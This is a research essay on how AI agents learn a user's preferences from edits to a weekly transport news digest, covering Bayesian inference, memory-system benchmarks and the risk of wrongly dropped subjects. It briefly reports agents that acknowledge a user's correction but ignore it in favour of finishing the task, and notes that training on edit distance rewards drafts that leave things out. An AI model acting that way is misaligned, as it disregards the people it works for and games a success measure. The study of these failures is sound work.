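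Recognizing that a user is dissatisfied is generally easier than working out why. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model imitate five AI researchers who worked with agents. The model had to predict when the researcher would correct the agent, and then write the correction. It identified 95% of the points where the researchers had stepped in, but its correction matched the preference behind the real one in only 67% of cases.

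Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation in the light of new evidence, can show how much an agent should conclude from a cut. Suppose that each subject has a probability of 0.1 of being unwanted, which would mean about three of the 30 subjects. When an item appears, the analyst cuts it with probability 0.9 if the subject is unwanted and 0.3 if it is wanted. The second figure is plausible for an analyst who trims ten items to seven every Monday, since that removes 30% of the items whatever they are about. After one cut,

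P(unwanted | cut) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25.

After one cut, the subject is still probably wanted. An unwanted item is three times as likely to be cut as a wanted one, but wanted subjects are so much more common that they account for most of the cuts. To include another cut, the agent repeats the calculation with the latest result in place of 0.1. The probability that the subject is unwanted rises to 0.5 after two cuts and 0.75 after three. Each cut triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3, then 1:1, then 3:1.

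If an agent wrote a rule excluding a subject the first time the analyst cut it, then once all 30 subjects had appeared, it would on average have excluded 2.7 of the three unwanted subjects, but also 8.1 of the 27 wanted ones. If it waited until the analyst had cut a subject three times in a row, it would exclude 2.2 unwanted subjects and only 0.7 wanted ones. But with an even rotation through the subjects, three appearances take about nine weeks, and the analyst has to keep cutting unwanted items until then.

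### When three cuts are really one

The calculation multiplies the effects of the cuts, which is correct only if the cuts are independent of each other given whether the user wants the subject. This would hold for three separate decisions about parking, but not for three deletions forced by the same page limit.

Suppose the analyst's department limits the digest to one page in 30% of months. Parking items come last in the draft, so the analyst cuts them all in those months and otherwise keeps them if they want the subject. The probability of cutting a single wanted parking item is still 0.3, but the probability of cutting three in the same month is also 0.3. An agent that assumes independence would calculate 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, which is about eleven times too low.

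With the correct figure, three cuts in one month cannot raise the probability that parking is unwanted above 0.25, although the agent puts it at 0.75. Three cuts can't be more likely than one, so the probability of three cuts to an unwanted subject is at most 0.9. The probability that parking is unwanted is therefore at most 0.09 / 0.36, the same fraction as before.

The draft and the edited version often contain clues that several cuts share a cause. If the analyst cut the last three items every week, the likely reason is their position or a lack of space. Space is a less likely reason if the analyst cut a parking item from the top and kept everything below it. An agent can allow for shared causes by counting occasions instead of cuts, so that all the cuts in a month with a page limit count as one occasion. It can also look for months in which the analyst cut parking even though there was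 plenty of room.

### Checking a guess against earlier work

CIPHER infers a preference from a single pair of texts and saves it without comparing it with anything else. PROSE, a method by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, adds two checks. The agent writes a draft from its current description of the user's preferences, compares it with the user's own text, corrects the description and tries again, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and has a language model score, from −2 to 2, how well the user's earlier texts support each part. It discards parts whose average score is too low.

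Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that PROSE scored 33 percentage points higher than CIPHER on a scale where 0% is an agent with no preferences and 100% is one with the true preferences. But a version of PROSE that differed from CIPHER only in its better prompts scored about 21 points higher than CIPHER. The check against earlier texts added 1.7 points to the quality of the drafts. The researchers found that the preferences it removed had mostly been harmless, such as "be concise and direct", which the model would have followed anyway.

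A similar check could be much more useful in a digest, where a wrong rule can exclude a whole subject. The agent could search earlier editions for parking items that the analyst kept. In the Bayesian example, the analyst keeps an item with probability 0.7 if the subject is wanted and 0.1 if it is unwanted. The 0.1 allows for unwanted items that the analyst did not bother to delete. One kept item therefore divides the odds that the subject is unwanted by seven. After one cut and one kept item, the probability that parking is unwanted is about 0.05. After three cuts, one kept item lowers it from 0.75 to 0.3.

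PROSE learns from texts that users write from scratch. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose this partly because an agent's draft influences the user's final text. They also object that PRELUDE's simulated user accepts or rejects a draft as a whole, so a draft that meets 65% of the preferences can be accepted, as can one that meets them all. A digest agent has independent texts to learn from only if the analyst sometimes compiles an edition without it. Even one such edition could be valuable because it would not depend on the agent's selection.

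### Example, comparison or cost

Misra and colleagues mathematically analyse three ways an agent can read the same edit. Suppose the analyst trims a digest from ten items to seven. The agent can treat the edited version y′ as an example to imitate, which they call supervision, and learn to write digests like the one with seven items. It can conclude that the user prefers y′ to the draft y, without assuming that y′ is ideal, and learn that the shorter digest was better than the longer one. Or it can ignore the wording and record only how much the user had to change. All three readings leave out why the analyst removed the three items.

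The theory rests on an assumption about users that Misra and colleagues call the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user who receives draft y in context x changes it into y′, and π\* is the ideal agent. If users change y into y′ more often than the reverse, the ideal agent writes y′ more often than y, by the same factor.

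This is reasonable for an email, because the user can see what is missing and add it. In a digest, the analyst can't add a story they have never heard of. Let y be a digest with a parking story that the analyst wants, and y′ the same digest without it. The analyst might remove the story from y with probability 0.3 for lack of space, but add it to y′ with probability only 0.01 because they don't know about it. The equation would then imply that the ideal agent omits the story 30 times as often as it includes it, even though the analyst wants it.

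Misra and colleagues also assume that, for any draft, the user has at least probability γ of turning it into the ideal version in one edit. If the agent imitates edited versions, their bound on its error contains a term that shrinks as γ grows but not with more data. For a digest whose ideal version contains stories the user doesn't know about, γ is close to zero, and the bound does not guarantee any improvement. Learning from comparisons avoids this term but requires data that covers the relevant alternatives. Learning from cost requires the original agent to already produce good drafts reasonably often.

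To test the theory, Misra and colleagues trained a small Llama model on edits by two simulated users. One corrected everything that went against its preferences. The other, a "weak" user, corrected for only some of its preferences, chosen at random each time. The table gives the average edit distance for summaries after training, relative to draft length.

| What the model learned from | Edits by the thorough user | Edits by the weak user |
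|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Examples | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Examples and comparisons combined | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation worked with the thorough user but hardly worked with the weak one, as the theory predicts. For emails, comparisons alone gave the best results with both users. The model learned from 10,000 emails or 20,000 summaries, far more edits than the analyst will ever make, but the result still matters for how the digest agent should interpret an edit. An analyst who leaves some unwanted items is a weak user, so the seven remaining items are better than the original ten but not an example of the ideal digest.

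### Writing the rule

Even if the agent correctly identifies why the analyst made a cut, it must decide how widely to apply the rule. After the analyst cuts a story about higher charges at a car park, the agent could exclude follow-ups to that story, all news about parking charges, or all news about parking. The narrowest rule might let through another unwanted item next week, while the widest might hide a court ruling on disabled parking bays for years.

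Until recently, benchmarks hardly tested for overly broad rules. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, criticizes benchmarks for treating stronger adherence to preferences as strictly better, and reports that none gave an agent credit for correctly declining to apply a preference it once held. Two newer benchmarks partly fill this gap. One of them, *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), tests whether an agent uses a remembered preference only where it still applies and respects the limits set by the task, the audience or other people.

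Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether agents can learn how users want to be helped, such as whether to ask before acting. Four simulated users, based on television characters, went through 99 sessions each over four simulated months. They only reacted to what the agent did and never stated their preferences as settings. Without memory, agents chose the right behaviour 49.6% of the time. Three systems that search their memory for relevant passages did no better. A simple text file that the model read in full raised the figure to 59.2%.

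But the text file also led agents to apply preferences in the wrong context. Some of the users' preferences differed between work and private life. With the file, agents got both contexts right in only 14.4% of these cases, compared with 21.8% without memory. In 26.9% of cases, they carried the preference from one context to the other. One user asked the agent in a private session to deal with one task at a time. The agent saved this as a general rule, and most of the models later followed it at work, where the user wanted related tasks handled together. The digest agent could make the same mistake by leaving parking out of the analyst's board papers, if it prepared those too.

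Scope is only one part of a good rule. The agent should also store the conditions under which the rule applies, the exceptions and the evidence. After two cuts, an entry in the digest agent's memory could look like this:

- Rule: leave out routine news about parking charges.
- Scope: the weekly digest only.
- Condition: the digest would otherwise have more than seven items.
- Exceptions: court rulings, and anything about accessibility.
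- Evidence for: cuts on 2 March and 23 March, both in editions that the analyst trimmed to seven items.
- Evidence against: the analyst kept a parking item on 12 January.
- Confirmed by the analyst: no.

The two cuts are weak evidence, since a limit of seven items might explain both. An agent that stored only "Leave out parking" could not discover this later, because the rule would include neither the limit nor the kept item. An agent that stored the entry above can loosen the rule as soon as the analyst stops trimming.

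The agent could also ask clarifying questions, as the agent framework PAHF does. Asking "Should I leave out parking in future, or was it just too long this week?" can settle why the user made a cut when several more cuts would not. But Li and colleagues rightly treat repeated questions as a burden on the user, and the analyst makes two or three cuts every week, so the agent could save its questions for subjects where the answer would change what it does. In the Bayesian example, that might be after the second cut, when the probability that the subject is unwanted is 0.5. The agent should ask sooner if a rule would exclude a large subject, and it need not ask at all if it would only skip follow-ups to one story.

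### TellOnce and the corrections that agents ignore

TellOnce, a system for coding agents, makes these choices explicitly. When a user sends a message, a language model checks whether it contains a correction that should last. If so, the system identifies what the user objected to, what they were happy with and where the correction applies. It supports this interpretation with exact quotations from the message. It then compares the result with its existing rules and can revise or replace one instead of adding a duplicate. Each rule includes its scope, conditions, exceptions and supporting feedback.

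TellOnce turns "in this project, do not add new dependencies" into a rule for that project, but it creates no lasting rule from a request to add none "for this refactor only." If an instruction's meaning or scope remains unclear, TellOnce does not activate a rule. Zhou and colleagues tested this part separately with 192 instructions. The system accepted 113 of the 120 that should last, rejected all 48 that concerned only the current task, and held back all 24 that did not make clear when they applied. With a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it held back only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions.

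TellOnce learns from what users say, so it would learn nothing from a cut made without comment. This avoids misreading cuts, but the analyst would have to keep deleting unwanted items until they explained why. A digest agent could instead save such cuts as evidence and create a firm rule only when the analyst says something.

Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce to solve the opposite problem from narrowing, which is that agents often ignore corrections they have stored. They collected 32 long conversations between one user and coding agents, and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction by the user. From these they made 19 tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files. They then tested six models with the user's preferences in different forms:

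| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No preferences | 31.6% |
| Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with scope and automatic checks | 70.1% |

With Mem0, a common memory system, agents violated 57.5% of the preferences. Even with every rule in the prompt, they violated 45%. Some agents acknowledged a correction or repeated it in their plan but then failed to act on it. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task. All the preferences came from one user, so the exact figures may not hold for other users.

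Zhou and colleagues then tested the whole system with three simulated users. The agents first received corrections on a set of training tasks, then had to apply them to new tasks without further help. On ClawArena, a set of workplace scenarios, GPT-5.6 Luna broke at least one preference in 83.1% of rounds with Mem0 and in 34.7% with TellOnce. On travel-planning tasks, the figures were 53.6% and 13.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 93% of the travel tasks, compared with about 58% for Luna. But on ClawArena, Sol broke preferences slightly more often than Luna with either memory system, so a more capable model does not necessarily follow stored preferences better.

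The automatic checks accounted for part of the improvement. When Luna received the same selected rules as plain text on ClawArena, it broke preferences in 49.8% of rounds, about 15 percentage points more than with the full system. TellOnce can block an action or make the agent revise its answer, up to three times per message. It activates a check only after testing it on examples that follow the rule, examples that break it and examples where it doesn't apply.

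Li and colleagues' results suggest two causes for this kind of failure. The three systems that searched their memory rarely found the relevant preference, which was in the model's prompt for only seven of 334 sampled decisions. But some habits persisted even when the researchers put the correct preference into the prompt. On the five hardest settings, such as keeping answers terse, the models chose the right setting 96% of the time, but only 59% of their answers followed it well.

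So a digest agent could stop covering parking because it misread one cut, and still ignore an explicit request to include news about dial-a-ride buses. Leaving out a subject may be easier than changing a habit, because the agent only has to skip some items, but none of these studies compared the two. Automatic checks would help the agent follow the explicit request, but they would also make it apply a misread preference more reliably. A developer should therefore enforce only rules that the analyst has confirmed in words.

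## Why a wrongly dropped subject does not come back

An agent that misreads the analyst might keep surfacing rail freight, which the analyst doesn't want, or stop surfacing parking, which the analyst does want. In the Bayesian example, the analyst cuts nine out of ten unwanted items, so the agent can correct the first mistake after a deletion or two. The second mistake is harder to correct because the analyst can't keep an item that isn't in the draft, so the log will never contain a reason to bring parking back. After one cut, the probability that parking is unwanted was 0.25. It falls to about 0.05 if the agent surfaces parking again and the analyst keeps the item, but it stays at 0.25 for as long as the agent leaves parking out.

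With an even rotation, parking would have appeared about 17 times that year, and the analyst would have kept about 12 of those items.

### How many wanted subjects the agent loses

Suppose the analyst wants a subject but cuts 30% of its items for reasons specific to the item, such as a weak source. If the agent drops a subject at the first cut, the subject survives three appearances only if the analyst keeps all three items, which has a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343. The agent therefore loses the subject with probability 0.657. If the agent waits for a second cut, it loses the subject when the analyst cuts at least two of the three items:

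3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

Of ten such subjects, the agent would lose an average of about 6.6 within nine weeks under the hasty rule and 2.2 under the patient one.

| When the agent drops a subject | Loses a wanted subject within 3 appearances | Loses a wanted subject within 10 appearances | Drops an unwanted subject within 3 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first cut | 0.657 | 0.972 | 0.999 |
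| At the second cut | 0.216 | 0.851 | 0.972 |

Waiting for a second cut before dropping a subject has little downside, since the agent still drops nearly all unwanted subjects within three appearances. But if 27 of the 30 subjects are wanted, even an agent that waits drops 5.8 wanted subjects and only 2.9 unwanted ones. If the agent also counts every past cut and ignores the items the analyst keeps, waiting only delays the loss of wanted subjects, and the agent has dropped 85% of them after ten appearances.

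The agent drops subjects faster as fewer remain. With 30 subjects and ten places a week, each subject appears every third Monday. Once 15 subjects are gone, each remaining subject appears on two Mondays out of three, so its next cut comes twice as soon.

These figures assume that cuts are independent. If the same page limit causes both cuts, waiting for the second one before parking a subject gives no extra protection against parking it by mistake.

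At first, the analyst may not lose much. The digest still has ten items, and another subject the analyst wants may replace parking. But the digest now covers a narrower range of subjects, and the analyst notices only when something important happens in one the agent no longer covers.

### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. *The Hot Stove Effect* (Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell, 2023) gives the example of people who have a bad meal at a good restaurant. They tend not to return, so they never find out that they were unlucky. The opposite mistake gets corrected, because people who have a good meal at a bad restaurant go back and find out that it is bad.

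Denrell and March showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. In the digest, if a subject produces a few excellent stories and many dull ones, the analyst is likely to cut one of its stories early. A newly discovered subject has no kept items to offset its first cut. Denrell and March also found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but makes learners stay longer with options that really are bad. This tradeoff is usually worthwhile for the digest agent, because the analyst can remove an unwanted item with one deletion.

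A cautious developer might have the agent surface parking less often instead of never. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that this still produces a bias. In his example, a learner tries an option whose payoffs follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. The learner takes k payoffs, then h more if their average was positive or l more if it was negative, and finally averages everything. The expected result is

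−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. With k = 2, h = 10, l = 1 and σ = 1, this is −0.141, although the true value is zero, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

Later payoffs dilute a good start more than a bad one because more of them follow a good start. If the first two payoffs average 1, they add up to 2, and ten more payoffs around zero bring the expected average down to 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1 and only one more payoff around zero follows, the expected average rises to −2/3, or −0.67.

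If an agent surfaces a subject less after cuts, its log can understate how often the analyst keeps items on that subject. Suppose the analyst keeps 70% of items on a wanted subject. The agent surfaces two items, then ten more if the analyst kept both, but only one more otherwise. On average, the log will show 75% kept after two kept items, 57% after one cut, and 23% after two cuts. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the average is 63%, below the true rate of 70%.

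Denrell also examined learners who apply Bayes' rule correctly and so allow for small samples. Their beliefs are unbiased when averaged over many learners and true values. But if the true values and payoffs follow normal distributions, and learners sample more when their belief is higher, most learners still end up with a belief below the average. These low beliefs stay moderate because they rest on few observations. High beliefs are rarer, but they balance out the low ones because they rest on many observations and can be more extreme.

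Cuts are yes-or-no decisions, which normal distributions model poorly, but the result suggests that an agent could be right on average and still underrate most subjects. A digest agent has to include or exclude each subject, so its errors don't average out. A Bayesian agent would at least be less certain of estimates based on few items, but the instruction "Leave out parking" doesn't record that uncertainty.

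### Apple tasting

Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced it. Apples arrive one at a time, and the learner either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. In the digest, a wanted item corresponds to a good apple, and showing an item to the user corresponds to tasting it.

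Helmbold and colleagues later proved an upper limit on the number of mistakes, and Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give a short proof. Take a learner that finds out the truth about every apple, including those it discards. Suppose it tastes at most M₊ rotten apples and discards at most M₋ good ones. Then there is another learner that finds out only by tasting, and whose expected number of mistakes over T apples is at most

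M₊ + 2√(T·M₋).

The new learner copies the original, except that when the original would discard an apple, it tastes the apple anyway with probability √(M₋/T). The terms cover three sources of mistakes:

- M₊ is the number of rotten apples that the original learner would taste too.
- One √(T·M₋) is for good apples that the learner discards before a trial reveals the error. Each of the M₋ errors takes about √(T/M₋) good apples to discover, and M₋ × √(T/M₋) = √(T·M₋).
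- The other √(T·M₋) is for rotten apples that the learner tastes as trials. There are at most T occasions, each with probability √(M₋/T).

Suppose an agent decides whether to surface each of 30 subjects on 30 Mondays, so T = 900, and the digest has unlimited room. The agent starts out wrong about seven subjects, surfacing three that the analyst doesn't want and leaving out four that the analyst does. It corrects each error as soon as it gets feedback on it, so M₊ = 3 and M₋ = 4. The agent would make at most seven mistakes if it got feedback on everything, but the limit rises to 3 + 2√3,600 = 123 if it gets feedback only on what it surfaces. In the second case, it would surface each excluded subject with probability 1/15, which adds at most two trial items per Monday on average.

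An agent that never tried excluded subjects would leave out the four wanted ones every week. Over 30 Mondays, it would make 3 + 4 × 30 = 123 mistakes, the same as the limit for the agent that runs trials. Over 120 Mondays, it would make 483, while the other agent's limit would be 243. The benefit of trials therefore takes time to appear, and an operator who judges them after a few months may conclude that they don't help.

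The limit applies only if the feedback is always right, meaning the analyst cuts every unwanted item and nothing else. In that case, the agent could do even better by surfacing every subject until the analyst cuts it and then dropping it for good. It would make one mistake per unwanted subject, however long it ran. But if the analyst also cuts 30% of wanted items, the same strategy loses two-thirds of the wanted subjects in nine weeks.

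Raman and colleagues also proved that, when feedback is unreliable, a learner need not make more than 3√(L·T·ln T) more mistakes on average than the best fixed rule over T decisions. L, the Littlestone dimension, measures how varied the possible rules are, and it is 30 if the analyst might want any combination of the 30 subjects. For T = 900, the limit is about 1,286, which is more than the number of decisions, so it guarantees nothing. It drops below the number of decisions only after 69 Mondays. The limit covers the worst possible sequence of items and reactions, and a real analyst is probably much easier to learn from, but someone who runs a weekly digest can take little reassurance from the theory.

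*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proved that learners with reliable feedback don't need random trials. Whenever a randomized learner can succeed, one that follows fixed rules can too, though it may make somewhat more mistakes. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) let the learner choose the order of the apples, as a company chooses which applicants to interview first. The number of mistakes then sometimes grows only with the logarithm of the number of apples if feedback is reliable, but if it is unreliable, the number of additional mistakes still grows at least roughly with the square root. A digest agent can choose what to try first, but this may not help much because the analyst's cuts are unreliable feedback.

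### Whether language models go back

A language model could in principle make up for the missing evidence by trying a dropped subject again, but experiments suggest that models seldom do this by themselves. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model delegated 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two assistants. One assistant was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the model could see how each had done so far. Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one assistant within the first few rounds and stay with it, often choosing the worse one. UCB, which adds a bonus for rarely tried options, mostly chose the better assistant and still occasionally checked the other.

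In a larger experiment, Choi and colleagues explicitly told agents to balance exploration and exploitation. This often worked worse than choosing at random. A developer who adds "remember to try new subjects" to the digest agent's prompt should therefore check whether the instruction has any effect.

Other studies found similar behavior. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models that had found the better of two options rarely checked the other again. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that training a model on such tasks improved its overall results but made it more likely to abandon the best option permanently.

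In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observed something closer to a stored preference. Agents played text games with unfamiliar rules and carried what they had learned from one attempt to the next. In a game about making gems, one combination of ingredients failed, and an agent using Claude Opus 5 added a rule to its prompt against many other combinations it had never tried, one of which would have worked. After a disappointing attempt, the agents set a new personal best on the next attempt 22% of the time, compared with 33% for the three best human players of each game, a selection that favors the humans.

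With Kimi K3, memory systems that kept complete records did better than those that extracted lessons, but they didn't do so consistently with Opus 5. A complete record would at least show that the lesson "Leave out parking" is based on a single cut. But it can't include the analyst's reactions to parking stories that the agent never showed them.

Some models repeat what has failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models after a tool call had failed. They became more likely to make the same call again, and repeated it exactly in 19% of cases. This was mainly because the text of the call was now in their context, so they were copying it rather than deciding to retry.

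Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash avoided a risky option right after a large loss, but mostly returned to their earlier behaviour one round later. The models could see the payoff they would have received from the option they had not chosen, whereas the digest agent gets no such information about a subject it has dropped.

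These experiments show that models can give up on an option too early. They don't show how often a digest agent would, because none involved a user who edits drafts and some offered the model only two options.

The problem may spread as developers add filters to save money. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a cheap model predict how useful each possible action will be, so that an expensive model carries out only the promising ones. The results then improve the cheap model's predictions, but if it underrates an action that is then never carried out, there is no result to correct it. Wang and colleagues accept that such a filter can't replace exploration where its predictions are uncertain.

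### Why the shortest draft can score best

Edit distance, the usual measure of success, makes the problem worse because it can favor a shorter draft even when the analyst gets less from it. Suppose the agent delivers ten items of 100 tokens each and the analyst cuts three. The edit distance is 300 tokens, and the analyst has seven useful items. If the agent had delivered only the four safest items and the analyst had kept them all, the edit distance would be zero, the same as for an empty draft, but the analyst would have only four useful items.

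An agent that writes down preferences doesn't necessarily try to minimize edits. But developers who train an agent on edit distance, or use edit distance to choose between two versions, will favour versions that leave out more. Requiring ten items per draft would prevent short drafts, but the agent could still fill all ten places with the subjects the user is least likely to edit.

A better measure would also give credit for items that the analyst keeps. Let b be the benefit of a kept item, c the cost of a cut, and p the probability that the analyst keeps the item. Surfacing the item is worthwhile if p·b is greater than (1 − p)·c, or

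p > c / (b + c).

If only edits count, the value of a kept item, b, is zero, and an item is never worth surfacing unless the analyst is certain to keep it. If a kept item does as much good as a cut item does harm, the probability that the analyst keeps it, p, has to be above 0.5. In the Bayesian example, the analyst would keep the next parking item with probability 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55 after one cut, so the agent should surface it. After two cuts, the probability falls to 0.4, which is below the threshold, but another try might still be worthwhile for what the agent would learn.

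Fewer cuts can also make a wrong rule look right. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decisions such as bail, where a court learns whether defendants reoffend only if it releases them. In one of its examples, all the visible cases agree with the model, so retraining on them makes the model as extreme as its settings allow. Similarly, the analyst will make fewer cuts once the agent drops parking, whether or not they wanted it, because 30% of parking items would have led to a cut.

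### Can the user ask for what is missing?

The analyst could add a missing story or ask for more on a subject, and edit distance counts additions. If the analyst added three missing items of 100 tokens each to the four-item draft, it would score 300, the same as the ten-item draft. A single addition could also show the agent that its rule against covering parking is wrong.

This works only if the analyst hears about the story elsewhere, notices that it isn't in the digest and adds it. If that happens for one parking story in a hundred, and 17 stories are missing each year, the probability of at least one addition within a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 16%. If it happens for one story in ten, the probability rises to 83%. So additions are a good safeguard only when the analyst follows the subject closely through other sources instead of relying on the digest.

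Users are also more likely to add back a subject that is widely discussed. If the agent wrongly drops both electric cars and dial-a-ride buses, the analyst will soon see a headline about electric cars and may complain, but may hear nothing about the buses for months. Such corrections could restore popular subjects and leave obscure ones out, which would add to popularity bias.

The analyst could instead open the agent's memory and look for bad rules. This doesn't require knowing which stories are missing, but the analyst has to think of looking. Spam filters show how weak this safeguard can be. Raman and colleagues point out that users often don't check their spam folder, even though it contains everything the filter removed. A line at the end of each digest that names the excluded subjects and gives the number of stories left out that week would at least let the analyst see this information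 while reading the digest.

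## Evidence that memory narrows what agents offer

The estimates for the transport analyst use invented numbers. In 2026, two research groups each found that language models offer less variety when they have access to memories of a user. However, both groups tested answers to single questions, not a digest that someone edits every week.

### Ten answers to the same question

MemBubble, the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, contains 1,000 test cases, each with an open question and a history of conversations. To build each history, the researchers took a real chatbot conversation in which a user had expressed a preference and mixed it at random with up to 50 unrelated conversations in the same language. The histories averaged about 38 conversations. In one case, a user had written in French that the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny had opened new musical horizons for her, and the question was which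 musician should represent a country at a diplomatic event.

Six models answered every question ten times with no memory, ten times with the full history in the prompt, and ten times with each of five memory systems. NaiveRAG, the simplest system, finds the past conversations most similar to the question and gives them to the model unchanged. The other four (MemoryBank, A-Mem, mem0 and MemoryOS) first use a language model to turn the conversations into summaries, linked notes or short facts about the user.

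Another language model then sorted the ten answers into kinds, by whether a user who had seen one would gain much from another. Distinct-k is the number of kinds among k answers. Class entropy also reflects how evenly the answers are spread:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of answers of kind j. Class entropy is 0 bits if all ten answers are of one kind and about 3.3 bits if each is of a different kind.

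Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna named the cellist Yo-Yo Ma seven times and three other musicians once each. Distinct-k is therefore 4, and class entropy is

0.7 × 0.51 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.36 bits.

If the model had named two of the musicians three times each and the other two twice each, distinct-k would still be 4, but class entropy would be 1.97 bits. With four of the five memory systems, the model named Metheny all ten times, so distinct-k fell to 1 and class entropy to 0. With NaiveRAG, four of the ten answers gave France as the country, although Metheny is American.

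The table gives the average change across the six models, compared with no memory.

| What the model received | Distinct-k | Class entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | +1.8% | +2.4% |
| MemoryOS | −16.5% | −21.8% |
| NaiveRAG | −17.1% | −22.8% |
| MemoryBank | −28.6% | −39.6% |
| A-Mem | −28.7% | −39.9% |
| mem0 | −33.9% | −46.7% |

Averaged over the five memory systems, class entropy was 34.1% lower than without memory and 34.7% lower than with the full history. With a memory system, GPT-5.6 Luna gave a single kind of answer in about 34% of cases, compared with 9.5% with the full history and about 6% without memory.

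GPT-6 Sol lost the most variety, with class entropy falling from 1.46 bits without memory to 0.67 with mem0. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost the least, falling from 0.76 bits to 0.57, but it also had the least variety without memory.

The figures depend on how well the language model sorted the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.76 and 0.79 against two people who sorted the answers, and the two people scored 0.84 against each other. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain a drop that appears with every model and every memory system.

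### Why the full history narrowed less

Giving a model the full history, which contains everything the memory systems had to work with, hardly changed the variety of its answers on average. A model can therefore have access to a preference without applying it every time. Tan and colleagues conclude that processing the history into memory plays an important part in the loss of variety.

It is less clear which part of the processing narrows the answers. NaiveRAG selects conversations without rewriting them, giving the model five instead of about 38, and it still lowered class entropy by 23%. Those five probably include the one about the preference, since the question is on the same topic. Three of the systems that rewrite the history narrowed the answers much more than NaiveRAG, but MemoryOS narrowed them slightly less.

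Another possible explanation is that models overlook one remark about a guitarist among some 30,000 tokens of other conversation. An experiment with 200 of the cases fits this explanation. When the history contained only the conversation with the preference, the four systems that rewrite lost 1.2 to 1.4 kinds of answer in ten attempts. When the researchers added as many as 100 other conversations, the loss shrank to 0.4 to 0.9.

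The full history also lowered the class entropy of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1.37 to 1.03 bits, which was about as bad as NaiveRAG and worse than MemoryOS. But it raised the class entropy of GLM-5.3-flash from 1.14 to 1.36 bits.

A digest agent's memory resembles the histories that contain little unrelated talk, because it holds almost nothing except what the analyst did with earlier digests. MemBubble offers only weak evidence that giving the agent the raw edit log instead of stored preferences would preserve variety. MemBubble's full histories are mostly unrelated talk, while every entry in the log would be about the same task.

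### Fixes that did not close the gap

Tan and colleagues also tried several changes that don't require a new memory system. An instruction to give each user a novel answer had little effect by itself. Rewording the question in ten ways raised class entropy both with and without memory, so the answers with memory remained less varied.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, above the main experiment's 1.0 helped little. With more reasoning, GPT-6 Sol's answers tended to become slightly less varied. Retrieving 20 memories instead of one reduced NaiveRAG's loss from 1.27 to 0.88 kinds of answer, but mem0's loss stayed almost the same, at 1.13 and 1.16.

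None of these changes makes the model consider whether a preference is relevant to the question. The other benchmark, PRISK, tested that.

### Profiles and retrieved conversations

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used PRISK to test 13 models with two kinds of information about the user. One was a profile of ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and a stated preference. The other was a set of passages retrieved from earlier conversations, which a language model had written to be related to the question but not help answer it. The models received neither, one or both.

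For the part of PRISK that concerns narrowing, Wang and colleagues combined 50 user profiles with 100 open requests for advice. They merged the answers for all 50 users into a list of options for each question, typically about 20, and had a language model mark which options would be useful to each user. Useful-item recall is the share of these useful options that a model mentions to that user:

useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|

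Useful-item recall is the share of useful options that the model mentions. For one user, 16 of 39 options were useful. With the profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned 12 options over 20 attempts, including seven of the useful ones, so recall was 7/16, or 44%. Without the profile, it mentioned 19 options.

The table shows useful-item recall in percent for four of the models and the average of all 13.

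| Model | No user information | Profile | Retrieved conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86.5 | 46.9 | 85.1 | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2 | 40.1 | 46.4 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.6 | 52.9 | 61.0 | 50.7 |
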